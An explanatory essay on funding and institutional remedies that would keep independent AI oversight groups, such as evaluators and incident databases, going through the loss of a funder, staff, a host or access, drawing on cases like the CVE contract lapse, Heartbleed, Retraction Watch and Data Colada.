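c / (1 − c)

If a main funder limits its share of a grantee's budget to 50%, each dollar the grantee raises elsewhere lets it accept one more dollar from that funder. But if an outside donor withdraws $400,000 from a grantee at the limit, the grantee must also turn down $400,000 from its main funder, and so loses $800,000. A limit like this protects independence but can make an organization less stable. A sensible version would let the main funder exceed the limit for a year while the grantee looks for another donor.

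### Matching the remedy to the cause

Different kinds of loss need different remedies, so a general grant to "make oversight resilient" could easily pay for the wrong thing. These matches are a judgement:

| What stops the work | Most suitable remedy | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| A funder leaves | Core funding from several sources, reserves | A crisis that affects all the funders |
| A key person leaves | A paid second maintainer, written procedures | Trust and contacts that belonged to that person |
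| The organization closes | A permanent host, public copies of data | Deciding who does new work |
| A lawsuit or subpoena | Legal defence, insurance | Stress and lost time |
| A cyberattack | Shared security staff | Exposure of several groups at once |
| Too few qualified people | Training | A shortage in the next year or two |
| A company withdraws access | None that a grant can buy | Most of the problem |

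### Core funding for several years

Core funding pays for an organization's continued existence rather than a single project. A multi-year core grant lets a group offer permanent jobs and spend less time raising money. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. However, the funder can't easily move the money if the work disappoints, and larger grants can also make the grantee more dependent on the funder.

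A funding deadline can threaten even a large and essential service, as it did the CVE program, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays the nonprofit MITRE to run the program. Their $57.8 million contract was due to expire on 16 April 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*). CISA extended it for 11 months at the last minute. Hours earlier, some members of the program's board had announced a new CVE Foundation to take over the program (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025).

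CISA later promised to continue the funding, but ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reported that even the board couldn't see what the new contract contained. CVE had existed since 1999 and security teams around the world relied on it, yet a single expiry date had still put it at risk.

AI funders could stagger their grants so that an evaluator's funding doesn't all end at once. If three funders each give a third of an evaluator's budget for three years, and one grant ends each year, the evaluator never has to replace more than a third of its income at once. Funders could also promise 12 months' notice before leaving, which would require little of them beyond giving up some freedom. Reserves matter too, because a funder that collapses can't keep its promises. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, its charitable fund failed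 with it, and the people handling the bankruptcy tried to recover grants that recipients had already received.

### A paid second maintainer

OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. In April 2014, researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from servers. The project had one full-time developer and was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, though it also earned money from contracts. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation persuaded more than a dozen technology companies to join the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Most of them pledged $100,000 a year for three years.

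The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and supported a code audit. OpenSSL became a much healthier project, but the companies had acted only after a disaster, and they mostly helped projects that were already well known. The Linux Foundation replaced the initiative with a broader body in 2020, but xz Utils still depended on one unpaid maintainer, and an attacker took advantage of that.

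Germany has tried to pay for maintenance before a disaster. In 2022 its government set up the Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, which put more than €20 million into about 60 open-source projects in about its first two years. The agency also started a fellowship that pays individual maintainers, which suits people who look after several small projects. The money has paid for security fixes and better tests, but the failures it prevented are hard to count. A government can also cut the budget in any year, so the agency could face the same problem CVE had.

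Funding a second maintainer makes most sense for projects that one person mainly runs, such as the AI Incident Database or Spiral-Bench. The salary pays for regular work as well as protection against losing the first maintainer, but the first maintainer has to spend time training someone trustworthy and give them some control. METR already has dozens of staff, so a second person who can do a specialist's job would help it much more than another generalist.

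### A permanent host and a spare copy

Retraction Watch, a blog about withdrawn scientific papers, spent years building a database of more than 42,000 retractions. In September 2023, Crossref bought the database and made it free to use. Crossref is a nonprofit that registers identifiers for academic papers and is funded mostly by publishers' fees. It agreed to pay Retraction Watch's parent organization $175,000 upfront, plus $120,000 a year, rising by 5% annually, to keep the data up to date. Over five years, the total is about $838,000.

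The deal gave the database a much steadier income, and the people who knew the data kept working on it. It also left the journalism outside Crossref, which was important because retractions can embarrass publishers, who are Crossref's members. Public data provide further protection, because researchers could copy the records if they thought the host was interfering.

An AI incident database could try something similar. UL Research Institutes might be a good host for the AI Incident Database because it is already a partner and knows the work. The editors would need a written right to decide what counts as an incident, and to take the data elsewhere if the arrangement broke down. A host with AI companies as members would need even clearer limits.

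Keeping copies of the data costs much less than setting up a new host, but it helps less. When the CVE contract seemed about to lapse, MITRE said the old records would remain available on GitHub, and VulnCheck, a security company, reserved 1,000 CVE numbers for new flaws. These measures would have helped for a while, but they could not have replaced the people who coordinate the program.

Written procedures can help a successor with new work if they are clear enough to follow. A funder could require a grantee to test them once a year by having someone other than the usual person run the whole process from the instructions. This might take a few days and would reveal a missing password or an unexplained step. It wouldn't help as much with investigations inside companies, because confidentiality agreements restrict what an evaluator can copy or share.

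### Lawyers, insurance and shared services

Data Colada is a blog by three behavioral scientists who look for errors and fraud in published research. In August 2023, a Harvard professor sued them and Harvard for $25 million after the bloggers alleged that some of her papers contained manipulated data. Supporters raised more than $300,000 for the bloggers' defence. In September 2024, a judge dismissed all the claims against them.

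The money let Data Colada's researchers defend themselves without risking their savings. But they were well known, the dispute was already in the news, and thousands of academics understood why it mattered. An obscure critic of an AI company might raise almost nothing. A legal defense fund set up before any lawsuit would be fairer and faster.

Funders could create a legal defence fund for critics of AI companies, similar to the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, which launched in 2023 with initial money from Google. That fund helps pay for lawyers when people face legal threats over good-faith security research, but doesn't represent them itself. Much legal work is confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how much difference it has made. A fund for critics of AI companies would need donors other than those companies. It would still be useful alongside a safe harbour, because a company's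 promise not to sue doesn't stop other people from suing.

Insurance works best when claims are independent. Suppose 20 small watchdogs share a pool, and each has a 5% chance a year of a legal dispute that costs $100,000. The pool would pay for one dispute a year on average, and if the disputes were independent, $300,000 would be enough in about 98% of years. But OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven groups in the same dispute. If each subpoena had cost $100,000, the pool would have needed at least $700,000. A larger funder could promise to cover such a year, and one law firm might handle several similar subpoenas for less. Commercial insurers may also be more willing to cover the watchdogs if someone else covers the rare, very expensive cases.

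Shared administration can save small groups a lot of work. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives donations for a smaller project and handles its accounts, often for 5–10% of the money. Ashgro, one such sponsor, is listed as the recipient of eight of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants. Granted AI's *Responsible Ai Collaborative* notes that the AI Incident Database's expenses go through the Players Philanthropy Fund, which also received three of the 2025 grants for other projects.

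Using the same fiscal sponsor saves projects money but creates a shared point of failure. In 2024 the Open Collective Foundation, an American fiscal sponsor, announced that it would close, and more than 600 projects had to find another home by the end of the year. Funders can ask a sponsor how quickly projects could leave with their money. They can also pay for security engineers to serve several evaluators, which would spread a cost that METR can afford but an individual can't. But the engineers shouldn't keep all the evaluators' confidential data in one system, because a single break-in could then damage every evaluator's relationship with AI companies.

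### Training more evaluators

Training is the only remedy here that increases the number of people who can do the work. Coefficient Giving has supported MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, and BlueDot Impact, which has taught more than 4,500 people through online courses. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, but that figure includes people who join AI companies and doesn't show how many become independent evaluators.

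A program aimed at oversight could place trainees at evaluation organizations and pay them to run tests alongside experienced staff. The main drawback might be the demand on staff time, because the people who can teach this work are already too busy doing it. Training also takes too long to fill a sudden vacancy.

Coefficient Giving also encourages grantees to consider higher salaries to compete for talent. Raising pay works faster than training people, but if it mostly moves staff between evaluators, it only increases what other evaluators have to pay.

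### What would a safer two-person database cost?

Suppose an imaginary incident database has two half-time editors. The prices in this example are assumptions, not figures from any real organization's accounts. A full-time editor would cost $125,000 a year including benefits, and a full-time engineer $160,000. A fiscal sponsor would add an 8% fee.

| Yearly cost | Basic | Safer |
|---|---|---|
| Two half-time editors | $125,000 | $125,000 |
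| Engineer, quarter-time | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Hosting and software | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Third editor, one day a week | – | $25,000 |
| Written procedures and a practice handover | – | $12,500 |
| Second copy of the data, with a recovery test | – | $5,000 |
| Security review | – | $10,000 |
| Legal advice and insurance | – | $15,000 |
| Sponsor's fee | $15,200 | $20,600 |
| **Total** | **$205,200** | **$278,100** |

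The safer version costs about 36% more. Suppose the lead editor has a 20% chance of leaving each year and would take six months to replace, for an expected loss of 1.2 months a year. If the procedures and the second copy halve the replacement time, they save 0.6 months a year for $18,900 including the fee, or $31,500 per month saved. If the third editor then cuts the replacement time from three months to one, that saves another 0.4 months a year for $27,000, or $67,500 per month saved.

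Both measures look expensive next to the $17,100 a month it costs to run the basic database, especially since an editor can fill many gaps later from old news articles. But the third editor also adds 20% to the database's editing time in weeks when nobody leaves. If the database needs that help anyway, the protection is almost free. Otherwise, a funder should probably start with the procedures and the copy. The security review and insurance protect against rarer losses that this calculation leaves out.

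Ordinary grants can cover these amounts. Cause IQ, which compiles nonprofits' tax records, lists a $550,000 grant from the Waking Up Foundation for maintaining the AI Incident Database. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 for the same purpose. A grant as large as the first would pay for the safer imaginary database for about two years. The two grants show that funders will sometimes pay for maintenance, despite the doubts in the database's own appeal, but a two-year grant only postpones the problem.

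### Where money doesn't help

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the organization, it closed an open call for proposals partly because it needed the staff to look for people who could start new organizations. The post lists the need for additional specialized third-party auditors among the gaps the organization wants to fill. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support.

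Coefficient Giving wrote these posts to attract staff and founders, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. Still, METR's trouble hiring is consistent with one. A funder could sometimes help an evaluator more by asking which tasks its scarce specialists can hand to someone else.

Money is least useful when a company controls access to its models. Paying OpenAI for more time with a model would make the evaluator a customer but wouldn't give it a right to see anything. Donors can pay lawyers to negotiate better terms for several evaluators together, or support research on laws that would guarantee access. They can also fund more tests of models that anyone can download. None of these would quickly replace access that a company had withdrawn.

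### Do institutions become too cautious?

If funders turn every small watchdog into a large institution, they could protect these organizations but make them less frank, and therefore less useful. An independent critic can publish an accusation the day it is ready, while a large institution may send it to lawyers, consider how donors will react, and publish a milder version a month later. Relying on a wealthy host is also risky, as the end of the Stanford Internet Observatory's election partnership suggests.

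The CVE program faces a related problem. A proposed amendment would write CISA's responsibility for the program into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). This could give CVE a firmer foundation, but officials warned that rigid rules might make it harder to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Their concern is reasonable because AI is quickly increasing the number of flaws people find. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* reports more than 67,000 flaws by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. The officials also have an interest in keeping their freedom to run the program.

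The objection to moving work into a university is much stronger for criticism than for record-keeping. An incident database needs servers, backups and consistent rules, and slightly cautious editing does it little harm. For a writer who challenges a company's safety claims, freedom to publish matters more than administrative support. Funders can support that writer's independent work by paying for legal insurance, a cash reserve and a colleague who can take over for a month.

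A small organization that depends on a single program officer for next year's salaries may censor itself more than an institution with its own income. A funder can reduce the pressure to self-censor by committing money for several years and promising in writing not to review publications before they come out. It should also be willing to renew a grant after the group has criticized one of the funder's friends.
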